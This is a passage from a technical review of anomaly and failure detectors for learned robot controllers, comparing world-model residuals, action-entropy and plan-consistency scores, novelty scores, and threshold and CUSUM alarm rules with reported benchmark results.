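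Disagreement is a weaker indicator of prediction error in unfamiliar situations. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between the two of 0.678 for actions from the task policy, but only 0.027 for random actions. The relationship also weakened as the starting situations became less familiar. Disagreement was therefore least informative far from the training data, where it would be most useful for detection. Adding a separate familiarity score improved the ranking.

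### The recurrent quantile predictor

PEDM's main predecessor is the detector that Danesh and Fern published in 2021. It uses a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) for each reading. The network has an internal memory and predicts the reading from earlier readings, but it does not receive the action. It can also produce random samples of its prediction. The anomaly score is the average distance between the observed reading and 40 of these samples, eight from each of five models. If the samples and the observation have the same standard deviation σ, this distance averages about 1.13σ in normal operation, so the score rises in gusty weather, when σ is larger.

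Recurrent memory improved detection on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, where the AUROC was 0.89 with the recurrent network and 0.78 with a network that received a fixed window of past readings. Using five models instead of one raised the AUROC on the lander from 0.82 to 0.86. But Danesh and Fern concluded that the false-alarm rate per step, around 10% across the tasks, would have to fall by orders of magnitude for practical use.

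A learned dynamics model can predict further ahead by taking its own predictions as inputs. In one study, forecasts of 10 or 20 steps were better at detecting a slowly drifting sensor, but worse at detecting one that suddenly dropped to zero. Alarms also tended to come later, by about the length of the forecast.

### Abnormal readings that remain predictable

One-step predictions can miss gradual changes, such as sensor drift. If a velocity reading drifts by 0.001 per step and normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.01, the drift is too small to distinguish from noise at any single step. Over 20 steps it adds up to 0.02, but a 20-step forecast also has a larger error than a one-step forecast.

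A constant offset can be even harder to detect. Suppose the altitude reading jumps to 0.5 too high and stays that way. The jump produces one large residual, but every later change in altitude looks normal. If the lander falls the same way at every height and the model has learned this, the residuals return to their usual size while the controller keeps acting on the wrong altitude.

Correlated noise, which Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect, is hard to identify from single-step errors for a similar reason. A lander coasting far outside its usual region may also follow predictable physics. A density model would detect the unusual position, so the two kinds of detector complement each other.

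### Transition probability and a guarantee

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a transition as out-of-distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. The definition covers changes in the dynamics, but nobody can check it from a single transition, because one outcome isn't enough to determine its probability.

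In practice, they instead test whether the observed next state differs from the one expected under the training dynamics. They deliberately include transitions that are random even in training. If a gust pushes the lander left or right with equal probability, the expected position is in the middle, so both normal outcomes would count as abnormal.

The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one compresses the observed next state into a code, then rebuilds it from the code and the previous state. The anomaly scores are the five reconstruction errors. Because each autoencoder receives the observed next state, it might rebuild an abnormal state accurately, as Bouman and Heskes found with ordinary autoencoders.

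To set a threshold, Prashant and colleagues record reconstruction errors in the training environment and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position δn in this list of n errors, where δ is a chosen value between 0 and 1. The detector raises an alarm only if all five new errors reach the threshold. The paper states that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning the detector would catch at least that share of abnormal transitions.

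But the sorted list contains only normal errors, so it doesn't show how large abnormal errors will be. With δ at 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors, so about 95% of them exceed it. An alarm requires all five errors to exceed the threshold, so between 75% and 95% of normal steps will raise one. If abnormal errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, the detector will also catch at least 75% of abnormal steps. A detector that raised alarms at random on 75% of all steps would meet the same guarantee. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

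A threshold near the other end of the list provides a more useful guarantee. With δ at 0.99, at most about 1% of normal steps raise an alarm, but no detection rate is guaranteed. The 1% bound assumes that new normal errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive steps of one flight violate this assumption, and so does a change of policy. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes the same calibration as a guarantee of accepting normal data, and adds that calibration alone guarantees neither detection nor physical safety.

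For altered dynamics on the lander, the detector had an AUROC of 0.762 and PEDM 0.648. This supports using the reconstruction errors for ranking, but AUROC doesn't measure how many faults a particular δ would catch, so the reported AUROCs don't test the guarantee.

### World-model residuals

Some controllers come with a dynamics model already. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains its policy largely on sequences generated by a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, keep it running. At each step it predicts the next 16 observations and rewards, using actions that the policy would choose in the predicted states. Once those steps have passed, the detector computes two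 averages:

observation residual = (1/n) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|,

reward residual = (1/n) Σᵢ |r̂ₜ₊ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ|,

with n = 16. The observation residual is also an average over the individual readings.

In one test, someone hit a 600 g drone with a broomstick as it flew around a square. The observation residual peaked clearly, then returned to its earlier level as the drone recovered. In simulation, a comparable push raised this residual from below 0.25 to over 0.5. The real drone's residual fluctuated more throughout the flight, partly because the drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The reward residual fell slightly at the impact, so an alarm that used only rewards would have missed it.

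A test with a simulated robot arm shows why a fixed threshold can fail. The residual reached about 1.5 while the arm picked up a ball in normal operation, then dropped to about 0.4 once the ball was in place. When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint, the residual rose only to about 1.0. A threshold low enough to detect this fault would also have triggered a false alarm during the normal pick-up.

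Residuals stay above zero in normal use because no learned model is exact. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) measured residuals on four simulated robot tasks and found that they were always higher after a change of camera viewpoint than after a change in the robot's starting position. In one kitchen task, the typical residual late in an episode was 4.89 for the camera change and 3.56 for the starting position, so the useful signal was a rise of about a third over a large baseline.

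### The three-standard-deviation rule

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use these residuals to trigger retraining automatically. They compute a rolling mean and standard deviation for each residual, and retraining starts when either residual is more than three standard deviations from its mean.

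If a residual were Gaussian, about one normal step in 370 would exceed this limit. Their model car runs at 20 steps per second, so each residual would cause a false alarm every 18 seconds on average. The alarms would probably come in clusters, since forecasts made at neighbouring steps cover nearly the same period. A fault that develops slowly can also raise the rolling mean along with the residual, so that the residual never crosses the limit.

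The rule detected several abrupt changes. Halving a joint's gear ratio made a simulated walking figure lose its balance, and the reward residual rose immediately. Moving the car's policy from simulation to the real vehicle made the observation residual rise sharply before the reward fell.

Domberg and Schildbach later put socks on the car's rear wheels, which reduced their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and earned about 20% less reward, but this time the observation residual hardly rose. The prediction error for angular velocity had a clear peak, but averaging over all readings apparently hid it. For example, if twenty readings each have an error of 0.1 and one of those errors triples to 0.3, the average rises only to 0.11.

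Their 2025 paper had already noted that some changes were indistinguishable from noise in the averaged residual but often visible in individual readings. Changes to the whole environment, such as altered gravity, tended to cause small errors in many readings, while a faulty joint caused larger errors in a few. Monitoring each reading separately would help detect a faulty joint, but each additional alarm can also raise false alarms. Neither paper reports false-alarm or miss rates.

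### A model that must not adapt

A world model can also hide a fault by adapting to it. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, encountered this problem in a detector for a robotic crane. A human operates the crane, but the method would also suit a learned controller. One network estimates the crane's dynamics, such as the strength of its motors, from recent movements and commands. A world model uses that estimate to predict the next state.

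Beddow and colleagues give the world model a fixed estimate from normal operation. If a motor drops to half its normal speed, the current estimate soon reflects this, and a world model that received it would correctly predict slow movements, which would shrink the residual. They compute one anomaly score from the residuals, divided by the model's predicted standard deviations, and a second from the changing estimate. Both scores are Mahalanobis distances from a set of normal runs.

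Beddow and colleagues trained the networks in simulation and tested them on 240 real runs, 160 of which included a collision or a weakened motor. The detector did 26% better than the best alternative with noisy state estimates from cameras, but only 3% better with accurate motion capture. The estimate also identified the faulty motor in 88% of cases when the loss of speed was within the range used in training. These results don't cover camera failures, because the researchers excluded runs with a blocked view.

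### ACTI

ACTI, short for action-conditioned transition irreversibility, adds a second model that works backwards in time. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks of the same size on normal data:

forward: f(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ sₜ₊₁ − sₜ,

reverse: g(sₜ₊₁, aₜ) ≈ sₜ − sₜ₊₁.

The forward model predicts how the state will change, and the reverse model predicts the change back to the old state, given the new state and the same action. Each model's residuals on normal data give a covariance matrix, which is used to compute the log-likelihood of a new residual, as in the velocity example. This matrix is the same in every state, unlike PEDM's predicted variances.

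The raw score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

Some normal steps, such as a leg hitting the ground, may be hard to predict in both directions. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other should cancel this shared difficulty and leave only what is abnormal.

ACTI then centres the score separately at each timestep:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t),

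where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the raw score at step t of 20 further normal episodes. In the robot-arm test, this would allow for a large residual while the arm picks up the ball and still detect a smaller one afterwards. The absolute value matters too, since a fault can move the raw score in either direction.

Centring requires episodes that follow a similar schedule. If the arm normally grasps the ball at step 60 but once grasps it at step 80, the detector compares the grasp with the wrong part of the profile. A robot that walks for hours has no natural timestep to use. With only 20 episodes, the estimate of σ(t) is also uncertain by about 16% if the scores are roughly Gaussian.

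Finally, ACTI averages the current and previous 19 values of z. If the centred scores are Gaussian before the absolute value is taken, z has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60 in normal operation. A fault that raises the mean to 1.20 shifts a single value by only two-thirds of a standard deviation. Averaging 20 independent values reduces the standard deviation to 0.13, so the same fault shifts the average by about three standard deviations. In practice, neighbouring scores are correlated, so the gain is smaller. Averaging also delays the alarm until enough abnormal steps have entered the average.

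Mittag and colleagues built a control called ACTI-Forward to test whether the reverse model contributes anything. It uses only −log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with the same centring and smoothing. In the velocity example, this score averages −3.19 in normal flight, with a standard deviation of 0.71. After centring, the normal step's score goes from −3.56 to 0.5, and the half-power step's score goes from 0.81 to 5.7.

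The reverse model brought no measurable benefit, and ACTI-Forward raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that centring may already remove the difficulty that the subtraction was meant to cancel. The two models' residuals may also be correlated, since both learn from the same transitions and actions, in which case the reverse model would add little information.

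## Uncertainty signals from robot policies that generate actions

Dynamics models are harder to use on robots that work from camera images, because predicting the next image takes a large extra model. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) describe the method as computationally demanding and noisy in *VLA-FAIL*. Many of these robots also learned from demonstrations alone, so there is no critic or reward to monitor. But their policies generate actions by random sampling, and a detector can use both the sampled actions and the policy's internal features.

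A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until they form a sequence of actions that suits the current observation. A flow-matching policy also starts from random numbers but moves them along a learned velocity field, which tends to be faster. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, so one policy can reproduce several ways of doing a task. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as π0.5, build on large pretrained networks. Many generate actions by flow matching, while others, such as OpenVLA, produce them one token at a time.

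Most of these policies output an action chunk, a plan for the next H steps. The robot executes the first k actions, and the policy then generates a new chunk. If H is 16 and k is 8, each chunk overlaps the previous one for eight steps. A detector can measure how unusual the policy's features are, how much several sampled chunks differ, and how closely a new chunk agrees with the previous one where they overlap.

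### Novelty in the policy's features

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine anomaly scores that need no failed runs, in a framework called FAIL-Detect. Their best score, logpZO, uses a flow model that maps familiar observations to standard Gaussian noise. The observation O consists of image features and robot readings from the last two steps. Starting at O, the detector follows the learned velocity field f for one unit of time and measures how far from the origin it ends up:

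Z = O + ∫₀¹ f(xᵤ, u) du, with x₀ = O,

z(O) = ‖Z‖².

This keeps the Gaussian part of the flow's likelihood and drops the stretching term, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

If O has 100 components, ‖Z‖² should average 100 on familiar observations, with a standard deviation of about 14. An observation that scores 160 stands out. One that scores 20 is even more unusual, but the detector flags only high scores. The house-number images were a problem because they were unfamiliar yet close to the centre, so ignoring low scores may matter here too, although Xu and colleagues apply the flow to image features instead of pixels.

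FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measures novelty by random network distillation. It takes e, the policy's own encoding of recent observations, and passes it through two networks. One of them, g, has random weights that never change. Designers train the other, f, to reproduce the output of g on successful runs. The score is

z(O) = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖.

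The outputs of f and g are close where f had training data and usually differ elsewhere. This difference isn't guaranteed, so f may match g on an unfamiliar input by chance. Using the policy's own encoding avoids false alarms over visual details that the policy ignores, but the detector will miss a glass obstacle that leaves the encoding unchanged.

VLA-FAIL includes a novelty score called LLMD, a Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the VLA's final layer, which form one vector for each planned action. These vectors also depend on the random numbers that the policy starts from, so Seligmann and colleagues always use the same starting numbers to keep the score from being noisy. The detector computes a separate mean and covariance for each position in the action chunk from the policy's fine-tuning data. Its score is the largest distance across the positions, so one unusual vector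 is enough to make it high. Computing the score takes one extra pass through the action-generating network, which can run while the policy samples its actions. Before deployment, engineers have to run the whole fine-tuning dataset through the model, which took about an hour for one task and is impossible if whoever trained the policy has not released the data.

### Spread among sampled actions

The simplest measure of spread is the variance of several sampled action chunks, but it works badly when there are several correct ways to act. Suppose a gripper has to pass an obstacle, and the demonstrations go either 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right. A well-trained policy puts half its samples at −10 cm and half at +10 cm, for a variance of 100 cm². A policy without a clear plan might spread its samples evenly between −10 and +10 cm, for a variance of only 33 cm². An alarm based on variance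 would be more likely to flag the well-trained policy.

FIPER uses entropy instead. It divides the range of each action component into bins and computes the entropy of the samples' distribution over them. With bins 1 cm wide, the two equal groups give 1 bit and the even spread gives 4.3 bits, so the order is now right. The action-chunk entropy, or ACE, is the sum over the chunk:

z = Σᵢ Ê(a⁽¹⁾ₜ₊ᵢ, …, a⁽ᴮ⁾ₜ₊ᵢ), for i from 0 to H − 1,

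where a⁽ʲ⁾ₜ₊ᵢ is the action for step t + i in sample j, B is the number of samples and Ê is the estimated entropy. The sum treats each step separately because estimating the entropy of whole chunks would take far too many samples.

Entropy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a robot can stack three blocks in any order, its first move has three correct choices and an entropy of about 1.6 bits, compared with zero when only one action is correct. Varied or careless demonstrations can also temporarily raise the entropy in successful runs. An alarm threshold has to allow for these increases, which makes real confusion harder to detect.

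Drawing multiple samples also takes time. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a monitor trained on failed runs, reports that generating ten samples instead of one took 1.5 times as long with the VLA π0 and 2.2 times as long with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens.

### Agreement between successive plans

STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency, compares each plan with the one before it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives the method. Suppose the policy plans at step t and again at step t + k. For the steps that both plans cover, let π̄ₜ be the distribution of the actions planned first and π̃ₜ₊ₖ the distribution of the newly planned ones. STAC draws a batch of chunks at each planning step, estimates a statistical distance D between the two distributions, and adds up the distances since the start of the run:

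ηₜ = D(π̄₀, π̃ₖ) + D(π̄ₖ, π̃₂ₖ) + … + D(π̄ₜ₋ₖ, π̃ₜ).

It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a high quantile of the totals from successful runs, such as the 95th percentile.

Comparing distributions instead of single samples helps with the obstacle. If half the samples go left and half go right at both planning steps, the distance is zero, even though two single samples would disagree half the time. But once the gripper has moved left, nearly all new samples go left too, so D rises without any anomaly. Successful runs also contain such moments, which raises the threshold and probably leads to missed failures. In FIPER's tests, STAC did no better than chance on a block-sorting task.

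The running sum can only grow, so it also reflects how long a run has lasted. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* compared it with a sliding window and concluded that the sum detects failed runs mainly because they last longer. In the simulations of Xu and colleagues, STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished. Generating 256 chunks for STAC at each planning step took 1.45 seconds, whereas logpZO took about 0.04 seconds.

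Large VLAs are too slow for such batches, so several detectors compare single chunks. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) average the squared difference between the new chunk and the earlier plan over the steps where they overlap. They argue that this average should stay small in normal operation. If the policy's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, and the observation changes by at most ε between steps, the average is at most about L²ε². Outside the training data it may exceed that limit, but their argument doesn't prove that it must, so detection isn't guaranteed.

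The argument also assumes that the policy has roughly one way to act in each situation. *SEAM* (2026) explains how this can fail. The policy generates each chunk from new random numbers, so it may reach for an object from above in one chunk and from the side in the next, although both would work.

ACC, the consistency score in VLA-FAIL, compares planned gripper positions in three dimensions. For each dimension d, it divides the average disagreement by v_d, the distance that the new plan covers in that dimension during the overlap. It then smooths the result:

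ẑₜ = (1/3) Σ_d (average of |old − new| in dimension d) / v_d,

zₜ = 0.9 zₜ₋₁ + 0.1 ẑₜ.

A disagreement of 1 cm contributes 0.1 while the gripper is moving 10 cm, but 0.5 during a careful movement of 2 cm. A lower limit on v_d prevents very large scores when the robot is almost still. Smoothing reduces the effect of a single change of plan, which can happen in a successful run, but it also delays the alarm. After a lasting rise in disagreement, the score takes about seven updates to rise halfway to its new level.

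A policy can also work well without consistent plans. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compared "delayed" policies, which don't depend on temporal consistency, with policies that execute chunks of actions. The delayed policies did at least as well on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. A consistency score therefore has to be calibrated on the policy it will monitor.

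### Smooth and confident failures

A gripper might miss a cup, close on air and carry on to the shelf. Each new chunk then continues the movement planned in the last one, so ACC stays near zero and STAC's sum hardly grows. The entropy is also low if the sampled chunks match. *SAFE* shows two VLAs behaving similarly, missing a grasp and then moving as if to place the object. A frozen robot can score even lower, because each plan to stay still matches the next one exactly.

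Zheng and colleagues observe that failing policies often keep producing self-consistent actions without making progress, although their detector relies on inconsistency. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that STAC caught only 44% of failed runs in two simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind.

The thesis therefore adds a second monitor, a general vision-language model that assesses from a video of the run whether the task is progressing. It requires a written description of the task but no failed runs. Using both monitors raised the share of failures caught to 93%, but also raised the false-alarm rate per successful run by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the models used, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something. Progress Probes address the same weakness and are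 much faster. They can detect a stalled task even when the robot's actions are smooth, because the task falls behind schedule.

Novelty scores can detect some smooth failures. Seligmann and colleagues found that LLMD tended to do better than ACC when a policy repeated the same attempt in a loop or reverted to default movements unrelated to the scene. Neither score helps when the features and actions both look ordinary, such as when the robot competently carries out the wrong instruction.

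The rule for combining scores also affects which failures a detector can catch. FIPER raises an alarm only if both novelty and entropy exceed their thresholds, so it misses any failure with low entropy, however novel the scene is. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either LLMD or ACC exceeds its threshold. It can therefore catch such a failure, but a false alarm from either score becomes a false alarm of the whole detector.

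### Tests on simulated and real robots

Xu and colleagues tested their nine scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a 10 cm camera shift partway through the run. They also tested every score except STAC, which was too slow, on a real two-armed robot that folds a towel and cleans up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Chance is 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. The best score varied between settings, so an engineer would need failed runs to know which one to use and match these averages. logpZO was the most dependable, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

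False alarms were the main difficulty on the real robot. The researchers either crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most scores did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Resetting the thresholds using successful runs from the changed scene helped, but a deployed robot may have no such runs. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the flagged runs were slow or jerky, so those alarms may have been justified.

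FIPER's tests covered three simulated tasks and two on real robots, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The researchers altered the objects or their positions to provoke failures. They used 50 successful runs of each simulated task, and ten of each real one, to fit the detectors and set the thresholds. These are the averages over all five tasks:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Average time of first alarm, as a share of the time limit |
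|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| ACE alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER (novelty and ACE) | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The times include only failed runs that the detector caught. FIPER's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair.

The detector caught 91% of failed runs but also flagged 35% of successful ones, which gives its average of 0.78. The target was false alarms in 1% to 10% of successful runs, but the test included altered scenes, and this version of the threshold doesn't guarantee the target rate even in familiar scenes. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but caught only 72% of failures and raised its alarms later. When only one of the two scores had to exceed its original threshold, the detector caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful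 runs.

These figures may all be optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type using its results on the same five tasks. Every method had this advantage, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Choosing the settings this way also requires failed runs.

STAC did better in its developers' own tests, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. On a simulated task in which two mobile arms close a box, it caught 99% of failed runs and flagged 6% of successful ones. The policy also closed 41% of the test boxes whose sizes it had never encountered. Three detectors that measured the novelty of image features flagged all of these successes, while STAC flagged 7%. This is the best evidence for monitoring actions as well as observations, because the scene was unfamiliar but the policy could handle it.

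On a real robot that pushed a chair, STAC detected eight of ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. An uninformative detector scores the share of runs that failed, so scores for different tasks aren't comparable, but different detectors on the same task are. Averaged over the 12 combinations of task and VLA, the areas are:

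| Detector | Chunks sampled per planning step | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | 1 | 0.89 |
| VLA-FAIL (ACC or LLMD) | 1 | 0.86 |
| LLMD | 1 | 0.82 |
| ACE | 32 | 0.79 |
| STAC | 32 | 0.63 |

ACC alone therefore ranked failures slightly better than the combination that Seligmann and colleagues recommend. They recommend it because it was rarely among the worst methods on any task and often gave earlier alarms. With X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered scenes, the combination detected failures earlier than ACC at similar precision, but it showed no such gain with π0.5.

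STAC's results on LIBERO-Plus depended almost entirely on the policy. Its average area was the highest of all the detectors with X-VLA, at nearly 1.00, and the lowest of all of them with π0.5, at 0.45. So a consistency score that works on one VLA may fail on another doing the same tasks.

VLA-FAIL increased the time per planning step by 1% to 2%. Seligmann and colleagues had to run ACE and STAC on recordings because neither was fast enough for live control.

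### What failure labels add

A designer who has recordings of failed runs can train a monitor on them directly. *SAFE* trains a small network on the VLA's last-layer features to give high scores in failed runs and low scores in successful ones. Someone has to label each run as a success or failure, but doesn't have to mark when it went wrong. The real-robot tests used 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, or 390 failures in all.

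Comparisons with such monitors can mislead because some methods that appear label-free also use failure data. In *SAFE*, the logpZO and random-network scores are each the difference between the scores of two models, one fitted to successful runs and the other to failed runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses failure data in its novelty detectors. In both papers, scores based only on action spread or plan consistency are label-free.

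*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a third matched experiment. The table shows averages over three combinations of policy and benchmark in each experiment. STAC-Single is a version of STAC that compares single chunks, and the SAFE figures are for its simpler network, which has no memory. "New" tasks are those not in the monitor's training data.

| Experiment and measure | Label-free score | Label-free: familiar tasks | Label-free: new tasks | SAFE: familiar tasks | SAFE: new tasks |
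|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, AUROC over whole runs | STAC-Single | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Huang and colleagues, AUROC over the first quarter | STAC-Single | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Park and colleagues, balanced accuracy | ACE | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

On familiar tasks, the monitor trained on failures led by 0.08 to 0.20. On new tasks, its lead shrank in two experiments, and it fell behind in the third. Huang and colleagues suggest that the VLA's internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a monitor trained on them learns details of its training tasks. The gap in the last row may be larger than it would be with a full-sized batch, since ACE had only ten samples per step.

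The run-length problem affects the *SAFE* comparison too. The simpler SAFE network adds up its outputs over time, which favours it when failed runs last longer. A second version, which uses a recurrent network instead of the sum, did about as well in that experiment (0.86 on familiar tasks and 0.79 on new ones), so run length probably doesn't explain most of SAFE's lead.

Comparing ActProbe with STAC-Single gives a more direct estimate of what labels add, because the two start from nearly the same signal. ActProbe is a small recurrent network that Huang and colleagues train to predict failure from the disagreement between overlapping chunks, the overall size of the planned actions, the elapsed time and the task description. On the policies in the table's second row, its AUROC was 0.76 on familiar tasks, 0.09 above STAC-Single, and 0.74 on new tasks, 0.06 above. Some of that gain must come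 from the extra inputs, so the labels may have added less.

Labels are also easy to use badly. SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, a kind of labelling that Sa and colleagues object to. In Park and colleagues' experiments, SAFE's recurrent version had an average balanced accuracy of only 0.59 on new tasks, about the same as ACE without any labels. Park and colleagues' own method compares only the highest-scoring step of a failed run with that of a successful one, and encourages scores to rise after the apparent start of the failure. It reached 0.81 with the same kind of labels.

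## Turning a score into an alarm

A detector needs a threshold above which its score raises an alarm. The threshold determines how many false alarms operators receive and how long a fault goes unnoticed, but it can't improve how well the score ranks abnormal steps above normal ones.

### Common threshold rules

One simple rule sets the alarm threshold at the mean normal score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed one standard deviation as a first solution, because their training data contained no abnormal samples and so they couldn't use the proportion of such samples to choose a threshold. If normal scores are Gaussian, about 16% of them exceed this threshold.

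Many anomaly scores are squared quantities, so their distributions have a long upper tail. If the score is the square of a Gaussian residual, 12% of normal steps score more than one standard deviation above the mean, and 2.2% score more than three above it. The second figure is about 16 times the 0.13% expected if the score itself were Gaussian.

A percentile threshold requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. 5% of the recorded normal scores exceed the 95th percentile, and roughly 5% of new scores from the same conditions should too. Mittag and colleagues use a high percentile for most detectors in their lander benchmark.

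For PEDM, the threshold is instead the highest score on held-out normal data. Its alarms came late, after 272 of a possible 334 steps on average. The false-alarm rate under this rule depends on how much data the designer recorded. With 15 held-out flights, a new normal flight has a 1 in 16 chance of containing the highest score of the 16, so the rate is about 6% per flight. With 999 flights it would be 0.1%, but the threshold would be higher and weak faults harder to detect.

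A constant threshold also has to be high enough for the noisiest part of a normal episode, so the elbow fault went undetected in Domberg and Schildbach's test with a simulated arm. A threshold set 0.3 above the normal average μ(t) would have been 1.8 while the arm picked up the ball and 0.7 afterwards, low enough to detect the faulty elbow's residual of 1.0. Like ACTI's centring, this requires episodes with a similar schedule.

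*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested the threshold μ(t) + cσ(t), where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of normal scores at step t. The constant c comes from the Gaussian distribution and is 1.64 for a target false-alarm rate of 5%. This threshold gave more warnings but also more false alarms, because it allows a 5% rate at every step instead of 5% per run.

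### Many chances for a false alarm

If steps are independent and each has a false-alarm probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, a 500-step flight averages 25 false alarms, and the chance of none is less than one in a hundred billion. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the flight to 1%, p must be about 0.002%. For Gaussian scores, that means raising the threshold from 1.6 to 4.1 standard deviations above the mean.

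Real scores are correlated, which usually lowers the rate per flight. Suppose the score stays the same for 20 steps and then changes to an independent value, so that a flight contains only 25 separate chances for a false alarm:

| Threshold | Normal steps above it | Flights with a false alarm, independent steps | Flights with a false alarm, blocks of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus one standard deviation (Gaussian) | 16% | nearly 100% | 99% |
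| 95th percentile | 5% | nearly 100% | 72% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 99% | 22% |
| Mean plus three standard deviations (Gaussian) | 0.13% | 49% | 3% |
| 99.998th percentile | 0.002% | 1% | 0.05% |

If the score never changed during a flight, the false-alarm rate per flight would equal the rate per step. A rate of 5% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to nearly 100% per flight. The rate per flight can never exceed n times the rate per step, so a per-step rate of 0.002% is safe however the scores are correlated, but it may be far stricter than necessary. It is also hard to estimate because a designer would need about 50,000 normal steps to expect one above the threshold.

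Some designers require several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. With independent steps and p at 5%, requiring three in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to about 6% per flight. In the block example, the rule would change nothing, because every high score lasts for 20 steps.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, which Yahja and colleagues applied to TD errors, adds up small deviations instead of judging each step separately. Mittag and colleagues give the one-sided version:

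gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k).

Here eₜ is a residual or another score, ν is its normal mean, and k is the slack, a small amount subtracted at every step. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. In normal operation the slack keeps lowering g, and the reset at zero prevents g from becoming very negative over a long normal period, which would delay a later alarm.

With ν = 0, a slack of k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a fault that raises the residual from 0 to 1.2 adds 0.7 to the sum at every step. The sum is 4.9 after seven steps and 5.6 after eight, when the alarm goes off. A single spike of 3 would add only 2.5, and the slack would remove it within five normal steps. If a fault raises the residual to 0.6, the sum grows by 0.1 per step and the alarm takes 51 steps. A shift smaller than the slack causes an alarm only if noise pushes the sum over the threshold.

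The choice of slack, k, depends on the shift the designer wants to detect. For a Gaussian residual e with a standard deviation of 1, the log-likelihood ratio between a mean of d and a mean of 0 is d(e − d/2). CUSUM adds up e − k, which equals this ratio divided by d when k = d/2, so a slack of 0.5 suits a shift of 1.

A threshold of 5 is too low for long flights. With independent Gaussian residuals, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per 940 steps, so about 40% of normal 500-step flights would contain one. Raising the threshold to 9 reduces that share to about 1%, but the fault that shifts the residual by 1.2 then takes 13 steps to detect instead of 8. A single-step threshold with the same false-alarm rate would be at 4.1 standard deviations, and the residual would take more than 500 steps on average to cross it under that fault.

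Nasvytis and colleagues add CUSUM to their DEXTER detector and call the result DEXTER+C. They run it on held-out normal episodes, record the highest cumulative sum in each, and set the threshold so that 1% of those episodes exceed it. This deals with correlation between steps, because each episode contributes only one number.

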